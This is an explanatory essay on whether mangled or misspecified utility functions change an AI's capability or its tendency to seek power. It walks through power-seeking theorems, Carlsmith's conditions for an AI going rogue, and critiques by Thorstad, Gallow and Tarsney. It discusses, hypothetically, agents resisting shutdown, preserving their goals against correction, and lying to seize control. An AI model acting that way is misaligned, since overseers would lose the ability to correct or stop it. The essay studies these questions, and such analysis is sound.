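# Does a Mangled or Inconsistent Utility Function Make an AI Less Capable or Less Power-Seeking?

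## What is a mangled utility function, and what might it change?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI are based on what an agent with one fixed, consistent utility function would do. Training may instead give a real system aims that are wrong, conflicting, or incomplete. "Mangled utility function" is a loose name for all such defects. It is an open question whether they make an AI less capable, or less inclined to gain power and avoid shutdown, or neither.

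Suppose a warehouse robot is meant to move parcels to the right loading dock. A sound utility function would score each day by how many parcels reached the right dock. A sign error could make the robot prefer days with fewer deliveries. If the function counted barcode scans instead of deliveries, the robot might scan one parcel all day. The robot could prefer a parcel at dock A to the same parcel at dock B, dock B to dock C, and dock C to dock A. It could favour dock A on Mondays and dock B on Tuesdays. Or it could have no ranking between clearing a blocked fire exit and finishing an urgent order, without treating the two as equally good.

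The sign error and the barcode count each produce a misspecified utility function, which ranks outcomes consistently but not in the way the designers intended. The cycle and the daily switch are inconsistent preferences, which no single fixed utility function can represent. The robot that cannot rank the fire exit against the order has incomplete preferences.

### What it takes to have a utility function

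Outcomes are rarely certain, so the theory scores a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of paying $100, a 30 per cent chance of $300 and a 20 per cent chance of $200. For an agent that gets one unit of utility from each dollar, the lottery's expected utility is 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. That agent would give up a sure $170 for the lottery, but not a sure $190.

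John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which preferences fit this pattern. Two of their conditions matter most here. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity means that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. If preferences satisfy these and two other technical conditions, the agent acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. The numbers are fixed only up to a change of scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling every number in the robot's function doesn't change its behaviour. Multiplying every number by −1 reverses all of its choices, but the reversed preferences still satisfy every condition, so the robot is still perfectly rational by this test.

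The robot with circular preferences violates transitivity, because its utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the write-up of a talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, treats such preferences as allowing the simplest kind of exploitation, in which an agent loses resources and gains nothing by its own standards.

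Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference, but adding a small bonus to one option shows the difference. If the robot were indifferent between the fire exit and the urgent order, one extra delivered parcel on either side would make it prefer that side. A robot that has no ranking between the two would still have no preference after the parcel was added.

The daily switch is the awkward case, because it can be described generously enough to look like one consistent aim. A robot that wants "parcels at dock A on Mondays and at dock B on Tuesdays" has a single aim that depends on the day. On Monday evening it would willingly leave the parcels where Tuesday's work can start. A robot with changing preferences wants, on Monday, that the parcels stay at dock A for good, and on Tuesday it wants them gone. The two robots may behave alike for weeks, but if they got a chance to lock the doors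 of dock A on a Monday, only the second would have a reason to do it.

### Reward, discounting and how far ahead an agent looks

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, the designers supply a reward: a score that arrives at each time step. The reward is a training signal, and what the trained system ends up pursuing may differ from it. In formal models the two usually coincide, and the agent picks actions to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the sum as

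$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 gives the later future almost full weight. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ). When γ = 0.9, that total is 10, the same as ten steps of undiscounted reward. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, and *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan from limited data, uses the same formula. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) gives this figure for what it calls the standard setting. If each of the robot's steps lasts a minute, the two horizons are ten minutes and an hour and forty minutes.

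Rewards beyond the horizon still carry some weight. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Marcus Hutter measures the horizon by the point at which half of the total weight has passed, which for γ = 0.99 comes after about 69 steps. An impatient agent discounts steeply. A reward fifty steps away keeps 60 per cent of its value at γ = 0.99 but half of one per cent at γ = 0.9. Hutter also notes that discounting by the same factor for every step of delay keeps an agent's plans consistent over time, while other fixed patterns of discounting make the agent inconsistent, leading it to abandon plans it made earlier.

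Changing the discount factor γ can change what an agent does even when its rewards stay the same. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because it gives little weight to the later 50, and a very patient agent goes left because it weighs the −50 almost as heavily as the 50. Only an agent in between goes right, where the undiscounted rewards add up to 0. A system can therefore appear to have the wrong aims when the problem is how much it discounts future rewards.

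### Power

Power, in this literature, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given position. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a number. They draw a goal at random by giving every state of the world its own reward between 0 and 1. They then work out how well an agent could do from a given position if it pursued that goal perfectly, and average the result over many random goals. (They leave out the reward for the starting position, over which the agent has no control, and rescale the total so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.)

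If the utility of each possible future is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently switched off has one future, with an average utility of 1/2. A robot that can either stay where it is or move to a second spot and stay there can choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With more places to stay, the average climbs towards 1.

An action seeks power, in the sense of Turner and colleagues, if it leads to positions with more power than the alternative does. This depends only on where the action leads, so a robot that rolls away from the off switch to reach its next parcel is seeking power just as much as one that rolls away to escape. The measure also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be off, the off state has as much power as any state can have.

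### Two separate effects

Capability is how well an agent can bring about outcomes, and it is easily confused with usefulness to the owner. The sign-flipped robot harms the warehouse, but it may be extremely good at preventing deliveries, because a sign error doesn't make it worse at planning.

An agent can lose capability and still tend to seek power. Suppose the robot's preference between docks changes every day, so that it hauls the same parcels back and forth and delivers none. It still needs a charged battery every day, and an off switch would still stop it, so it could still guard its charger.

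The reverse can also happen, with an AI becoming less power-seeking but no less capable. A robot with γ = 0.9 per minute may pack shelves superbly, because packing pays off within minutes. If it learns that someone will switch it off in fifty minutes, only about half of one per cent of the total value it is maximizing lies beyond that point, so even a modest effort to prevent the shutdown would lose more value than it gained. Short-sightedness does hurt performance on some tasks, since, as Hutter observes, for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. But the loss depends on the task, and for shelf-packing it may be close to nil. Even a misspecified function can remove the motive for power without reducing skill. For example, a robot that mistakenly gives its highest score to being off would use all of its ingenuity to get itself switched off.

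### The hopeful argument and the reply

The hopeful argument is that an agent with a mangled utility function would undo its own work. Seizing and keeping power takes a long plan, and each step has to look worthwhile to the agent when its turn comes. An agent with inconsistent aims keeps changing its mind and reversing its earlier steps, and a bigger project gives it more chances to do so. On this view, more intelligence might not help, because a stronger planner is also better at finding the odd outcomes that a mangled utility function overrates, and it would pursue one such error after another.

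The reply is that power is useful for nearly everything. Battery charge and working wheels are equally useful for getting parcels to dock A, getting them to dock B, or keeping them from arriving anywhere. An agent can therefore be confused about its goals and still know what would help it achieve them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Turner and colleagues later proved a narrower claim, that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and rewrite them as proper utility functions. If so, the scrambling would be temporary, which is a second objection to the hopeful argument.

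The two arguments partly address different cases. The hopeful one is about inconsistent aims and mostly doesn't apply to a sign error. The proof by Turner and colleagues covers agents that each perfectly pursue one fixed reward function, however strange, so it does not directly apply to an agent whose aims keep changing.

### What an AI would need in order to seek power

In a February 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the conditions under which an AI would seek power in the way that worries people. We can use them to ask which condition a given kind of damage to the utility function would break.

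Carlsmith begins with agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning, and the plans it considers must include ones for gaining power against its developers' wishes, which he calls "going rogue". It must also be coherent enough over time to carry out the plan it chooses. Carlsmith points out that people often fail this last condition, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and does not. The circular and day-switching robots might also fail it, but the sign-flipped robot is not at the same risk.

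The AI must also care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to both get power and use it. An AI that must finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, however much they would help. A low discount factor makes this condition harder to meet. But Carlsmith requires only that *some part* of the AI's motivation be long-term, so an AI with ten short-term aims and one long-term aim would still qualify. He warns that long-term motivation could arise without anyone intending it, for instance if a trained aversion to harm turned out to cover harm in the distant future.

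Finally, the AI's incentives must make going rogue the better choice overall. Carlsmith weighs how satisfied the AI would be with its best ordinary option against how much it values the power, how likely it is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how bad it would find failure. In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 10 to the robot, control of the warehouse is worth 100, an attempt succeeds half the time, failure is worth −60, and the lying along the way subtracts 15. The attempt is worth 50 − 30 − 15 = 5, which is less than 10, so the robot keeps working. If damage to its aims makes ordinary work worth nothing to it, the same attempt becomes the better choice, 5 to 0. A misspecified utility function can therefore *increase* power-seeking just by lowering the value of the alternative. If success were nearly certain, the penalty for failure would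 hardly matter, and even a modest desire for power could be enough.

Carlsmith says he does not assume that the AI has a consistent utility function or strictly maximises expected value. He assumes only that it gives more weight to more likely paths and that its attitudes to the pay-off, the path and the failure are reasonably separate. A moderately inconsistent agent could therefore meet every condition. His framework does not specify how much inconsistency would break execution coherence.

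### What the term can mean for current models

Current language models contain no written utility function, meaning a list of outcomes with numbers beside them or a line of code that computes how good a future would be. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights so that the model's outputs score better, but the finished model doesn't include the scoring rule. Carlsmith adds that a language model asked for a business plan may produce a decent one without choosing its words by predicting and comparing their consequences. In early 2025, he thought that AI agents, which act over many steps, already met several of his conditions at least weakly, including planning and coherence. He found it harder to judge whether they looked far enough ahead.

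A model's "utility function" must therefore refer to something else, either a description of its behaviour or its learned aims. In the behavioural sense, the model has a utility function if one set of numbers fits all the choices it makes when offered many options. Its learned aims are whatever inside it steers its choices towards some outcomes and away from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute among decision theorists about people. Some hold that utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, and others that it is merely a convenient way to write preferences down. The distinction matters in practice for AI because a model whose survey answers contradict one another has inconsistent preferences in the behavioural sense, but might still pursue a steady aim when it acts. The answers and the actions need not come from the same internal process.

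## Does an agent with the wrong utility function still seek power?

Whether the sign-flipped robot and the barcode-scanning robot would guard their chargers and avoid the off switch depends on how many aims make those things worth doing. The informal answer is that nearly all aims do. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. Turner and colleagues tried to replace such comparisons with a proof, and philosophers have since argued about how much it covers.

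### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues first leave the rewards unspecified and describe only what the agent can do. They then ask which behaviour is best as the rewards vary.

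Their main example has eight states, which we can picture as part of the warehouse. The robot starts in a corridor, where it can switch itself off for good or enter a room on the left or right. It can never return to the corridor. Each room has a doorway and two spots beyond it. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay on either spot or move between them. In the left-hand room, one spot is floor, where the robot can stay, and the other is a ramp, which it rolls off after one step.

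A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the discounted total that the best possible policy collects from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$. Turner and colleagues write their measure of power in capitals, and its formula is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ stands for the average over randomly drawn reward functions. The formula leaves out the reward for the starting position, $R(s)$, and the fraction in front turns the total into a value per step.

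If each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, the formula gives the same 1/2 and 2/3 as the earlier robot example. A robot that is off collects the same reward $R$ at every step, for a total of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the initial $R$ leaves $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction at the front of the formula, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, gives $R$. The average of $R$ is 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2.

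On either spot in the right-hand room, the robot can spend all its later steps on whichever spot pays more. The same algebra leaves the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below a number $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger one has density $2x$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The floor spot on the left has intermediate POWER. If the ramp gives more reward than the floor, the robot can collect the higher reward only on every other step. The spot's POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

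### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers depend on how we draw the rewards, and drawing them differently could reverse the order. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues base their theorems on a symmetry of the map. If we match the floor in the left-hand room to one spot in the right-hand room and the ramp to the other, everything the robot can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. In their terms, the right-hand options *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones. In the right-hand room, the robot can also stay on the spot that matches the ramp, an option with no counterpart on the left.

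If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of each matched pair of states makes going right better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. This means at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

"Most" has a precise meaning here. Start with any reward function and list every version of it that you can make by shuffling the same numbers among the states. Turner and colleagues call this list an *orbit*. Most reward functions favour right over left if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. (The formal definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, with a single function as a special case.)

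A small count shows how weak this can be. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight versions. Three favour the left room, three favour the right, one favours being off, and the version that rewards the corridor favours nothing, since the robot is already there and can't come back. Left and right tie, which the definition allows. If two states have a reward of 1, the orbit has 28 versions. At γ = 0.9, ten favour the right room, eight favour the left, three make the rooms equally good, and seven favour being off. The right room leads because of versions that reward both the ramp and a right-hand spot, since the robot can't stay on the ramp. So "most" can mean ten against eight, and it doesn't mean that real training would produce right-favouring functions more often.

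The shutdown result concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. Only where the agent ends up affects that average. Suppose a robot can end up off, at dock A or at dock B, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the other four favour staying on. With 99 docks and 100 different rewards, being off would be best in only one order out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any given resting place, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up somewhere else. An agent that is off can't reach the other resting places, so it tends to avoid being off altogether.

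This applies to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left would get the player killed at once, most reward functions make it better to go right, because staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open and dying leaves only one. This is true even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

### What the proof assumes

The theorems assume that the agent perfectly pursues a fixed reward function, that it can fully observe the state of its environment, and that there are finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks break the observability assumption and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they don't prove it. They also conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

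The most powerful position isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average across goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from a position can raise its score, even if most goals are slightly better served elsewhere.

The argument also applies to preferences that aren't written as a numerical reward function. Preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions correspond to a utility function, so shuffling the outcomes in the ordering shuffles their utilities in the same way. If staying switched on is the better choice under two thirds of the shuffled utility functions, it is also better under two thirds of the shuffled orderings. Where the symmetries hold, learning that an agent has consistent preferences is therefore some evidence that it will keep its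 options open, even if we don't know what it prefers.

That evidence disappears if the agent can have preferences about anything. In a formal model, a robot that is off can still choose "left" or "right" at every step, though neither has any effect. If it could prefer some sequences of these useless commands to others, being off would offer as many distinct futures as being on, and shuffling would favour neither. Nobody expects a warehouse robot to care about such sequences, but the number of options does depend on which differences an agent can have preferences about, and several of the objections to the theorem concern this dependence.

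### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking needs the third claim, and that the theorems don't establish it.

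An agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it, because it usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents that do seek power can stop well short of catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without trying to obliterate every rival, perhaps because they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

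Thorstad adds that if an agent already wants to disempower humanity, its resistance to being switched off explains why an off switch might not save us. The shutdown result doesn't explain why the agent would want to disempower anyone. POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent can improve its position in order to save whales or drink green tea. The conjecture about resources would help to connect POWER to disempowering humanity, but Turner and colleagues offer little argument for it.

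Thorstad then attacks the counting itself. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions now favour entering it. If we accept that result, the engineers have an easy way to retire a dangerous AI. Alternatively, we could say that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much alike and treat Dreamland much as it treats being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but anyone who gives it is no longer relying on the number of states. I think he is right that we can't use the count to forecast what an agent will do. Dreamland does less to weaken the worry behind the theorem, because an agent that cares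 about parcels would have no use for it, however many states it had.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose a robot values being off at 3, the left-hand spots at 2 and the right-hand spots at 1, so it switches itself off. Most shuffles of those numbers would have kept it running, but this matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more shuffles in which he does something terrible, but it hardly changes the chance that he would have had such preferences.

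Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some versions in an orbit may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about learned values. As one illustration, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is weak evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a real chance of success, but his more general point doesn't depend on this example. We need to know how training selects among possible goals before we can turn a count of them into a prediction.

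### If the goals really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we have drawn at random, and asks what we could predict about her. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Gallow uses himself as an example: being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

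Gallow gives every possible world its own randomly drawn desirability. He assumes that all worlds have the same expected desirability, that values above and below the average are equally likely, and that learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about the others. In a single decision between two plans with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would protect her life and the other would end it. With more options the odds can be uneven, but if each option leads to its own set of worlds, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being best when there are three options and at least 12.5 per cent when there are four.

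Gallow does find three biases. The first is that Sia leans towards plans that leave less to chance. A plan certain to lead to one world is as good or as bad as that world, while the value of a plan that could lead to many worlds is an average, which tends to fall nearer the middle. So the more certain plan is more often the best of a large set, and more often the worst. This result also assumes that the random desires follow a bell curve. Gallow sees no general reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind would make the future more certain.

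Sia is also more likely than not to keep her current desires. In Gallow's example, she can either keep her desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires and then certainly choose *a*. Changing is best only if she prefers getting *a* with changed desires to getting either prize with her current ones. If the desirabilities of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow calls this the most plausible item on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of goals that most agents would share. If it holds for real systems, an agent with the wrong aim would tend to resist our attempts to correct it. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

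The remaining bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, comes closest to the result of Turner and colleagues. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she cares about no other differences, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, and he illustrates the difference with Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or she can play, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible later choices, so random desires favour it, sometimes heavily. Similarly, he says that humans might threaten Sia's future choices, but a world with other decision-makers may also force more choices on her than an empty one.

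Gallow's result from comparing plans two at a time doesn't count against a general tendency to gather useful things early. Suppose nine of the robot's ten possible plans begin with charging its battery. With random goals, either of any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one, but the best of the ten would still begin with charging nine times out of ten. Gallow's own game of prizes has this structure. A deeper objection is to his assumption that Sia's liking for one world is no guide to Sia's liking for similar worlds. An agent that values delivered parcels will value two worlds with a thousand deliveries about equally, whatever else happens in them, but random desires of Gallow's kind can depend on any detail, including whether the robot has ever hurried.

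When commenters asked about this, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, and he asked them to propose a better one. I think that is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that we should expect power-seeking even if we know nothing about an agent's goals. But his choice also means that his results apply to goals with no pattern, and goals that come from training on a task would have one.

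### When positions can't be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is true in the original claim while making fewer assumptions. He drops discounted rewards. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, reaches one of at least three final outcomes, and maximises expected utility. He assumes that the agent's utility function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, and that the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

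In this setting, a position offers the agent a range of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it could have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing, destruction offers no lottery that survival doesn't.

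But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney applies Turner and colleagues' method of relabelling outcomes to such choices and finds that it guarantees less than one might expect. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B, going down offers everything that going up does, plus another option. Yet an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so the odds of going up or down are still even.

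He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, which we can illustrate with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, while the rest have 1/12 each. An easy-to-please agent that assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the last expects a utility of 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost, so it prefers the veto. A hard-to-please agent that assigns a utility of 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest expects 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost, so it prefers the boost. We therefore can't rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

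An error in an agent's utility function can change which kind of power the agent seeks. Suppose designers wanted a robot that would value any orderly warehouse equally, but an error made it value only one exact arrangement of parcels. The robot would seek the power to produce that arrangement, whereas the intended robot would mainly have sought the power to prevent a few disasters. Producing the exact arrangement could take much more control over the building and everyone working in it.

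The difference shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can veto and boost outcomes as it likes, so no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of dominating their surroundings, unless their prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require them to give up too much. He thinks it may predict relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power carries great risks.

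He doesn't claim that one agent's gain in power must be another's loss. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A misspecified utility function makes this more likely, since by definition the agent and its designers want different results.

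### What a consistent error changes

In the earlier sign error example, the rewards were 1 for being off, 3 for dock A and 5 for dock B. Flipping the signs turns these into −1, −3 and −5, which makes being off the best option, so the robot shuts itself down. If being off had originally been worth 3, both the original robot and the flipped one would avoid it. If it had been worth 5, only the flipped robot would avoid it. Across all six ways of assigning the three rewards, being off has the highest reward twice before the flip and twice after it. A sign error can make a particular robot start or stop avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't change how common that behaviour is among the possible goals.

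Designers' actual mistakes are probably more like the robot that counts barcode scans than like a random shuffle of the intended goal. Scanning and delivering both require working wheels, a charged battery and a robot that is switched on. Thorstad's complaint that training doesn't pick goals at random is a reason to doubt that an AI would have extreme or malicious goals. But the same point makes this robot more likely to have a reason to seek power, because an error that stays close to a useful task will usually keep that task's need for power. No theorem here establishes this, and it implies only that the robot would have *some* reason to stay on. Whether it would block a doorway to go on scanning, or do something worse, depends on what else it values and what it would lose by resisting.

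## Why does the answer depend on how far ahead the agent looks?

The barcode-scanning robot has a reason to stay on because it can scan more parcels later. That reason is stronger the more weight the robot gives to later rewards. At γ = 0, it gives them none and compares only the places it could be one step from now. A full battery or a guarded charger is then worth nothing to it beyond any reward that comes with that step.

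Turner and colleagues make this point with their two rooms. At γ = 0, the best policy moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the left doorway is as likely as the right one to have the higher reward, so the extra option in the right-hand room makes no difference. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a related post, states the result for any deterministic environment.

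Even so, a completely short-sighted robot would usually choose to stay on. From the corridor it has three possible next states, the two doorways and being off, so being off is best a third of the time. As γ approaches 1, that falls to about 24 per cent if the rewards are uniform draws between 0 and 1, because being off must then have a higher reward than every place where the robot could settle.

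The tie between the doorways also depends on drawing all rewards from the same distribution. Real designers would probably reward the robot for each scan and give it nothing while it is off. With a parcel in front of it, that robot would prefer scanning to being off even at γ = 0. But it would do nothing to prevent a shutdown due in ten minutes.

At the other extreme, the shutdown theorem holds exactly only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues extend part of it to γ below 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so at every γ close enough to 1. They leave it to later work to show that such an action is also optimal for most goals at those values of γ. Their claim that agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at others' expense is still a conjecture.

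One of their smaller results helps explain why shutdown matters so much to a patient agent. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two positions to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two positions differs by at most 1−γ. That limit is 0.9 at γ = 0.1, but only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient robot in the wrong aisle has therefore lost almost nothing, since it can walk back. The limit doesn't apply to shutdown, because a robot that has been turned off can't return to where it was.

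### A robot that can stop or go on

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. A robot can switch itself off permanently, which gives it a reward of $r$ at every step afterward. It can instead go through a doorway, which gives it a reward of $m$ once, and then settle permanently at whichever of $n$ docks has the highest reward. We draw $r$, $m$ and each dock's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and write $M$ for the reward at the best dock.

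Being off is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and going on is worth $m + \gamma M/(1-\gamma)$. If we multiply both by $1-\gamma$, the robot goes on when

$$r < (1-\gamma)\,m + \gamma M$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw falls below any such number $x$ with probability $x$. The chance that going on is best is therefore just the average of the right-hand side:

$$P = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

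The first term comes from the doorway. Its reward has a share $1-\gamma$ of the total weight and is a single draw, which averages $1/2$. The second term comes from the docks, which have the remaining share $\gamma$. The best of their $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$.

With nine docks, the chance is 0.50 at γ = 0, 0.70 at γ = 0.5, 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. A sign error leaves these chances unchanged, as in the earlier count, because flipping the sign of a uniform draw gives another uniform draw.

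With only one dock, the chance is 1/2 at every γ, so patience alone doesn't create a preference for staying on. Extra docks can't make up for impatience either, because the chance stays below (1+γ)/2 however many there are. At γ = 0.5, that limit is 0.75.

The docks may also be further away. If the robot must pass through $k$ intermediate states, each with its own random reward, γ in the formula becomes $\gamma^k$. With nine docks this gives:

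| Steps before the docks | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that would need fifty steps to reach the docks is almost as likely to switch itself off as to keep going. With γ = 0.99, it prefers to keep going about three-quarters of the time.

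To know how much the robot would sacrifice to stay on, we need the average difference between the two totals, not just these chances. With nine docks and one doorway, that difference is $0.4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Staying on is therefore worth an average of 0.4 at γ = 0.5, 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and 39.6 at γ = 0.99, where 1 is the highest possible reward for a single step. From γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99, the *chance* of preferring to go on rises by only four percentage points, but the average amount worth giving up to do so rises elevenfold. This bears on Thorstad's distinction between agents that find power useful and agents that would sacrifice a great deal to pursue it, because a more patient agent would sacrifice more.

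The chance rises smoothly because it is an average over many goals. A robot with one fixed goal changes its choice at a single value of γ. If being off is worth 0.7 per step, the doorway 0.2 and the best dock 0.95, the robot switches itself off when γ is below 2/3 and keeps going when γ is above it.

### Two agents in a maze

A robot that stays on may also get in someone's way. In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) computed POWER for two agents sharing a maze of 31 cells. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions. The AI agent then learns its best policies against the human's fixed ones. This setup represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. The two agents' goals are statistically unrelated, but each agent's reward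 depends on both positions, so a move by one changes what the other can gain.

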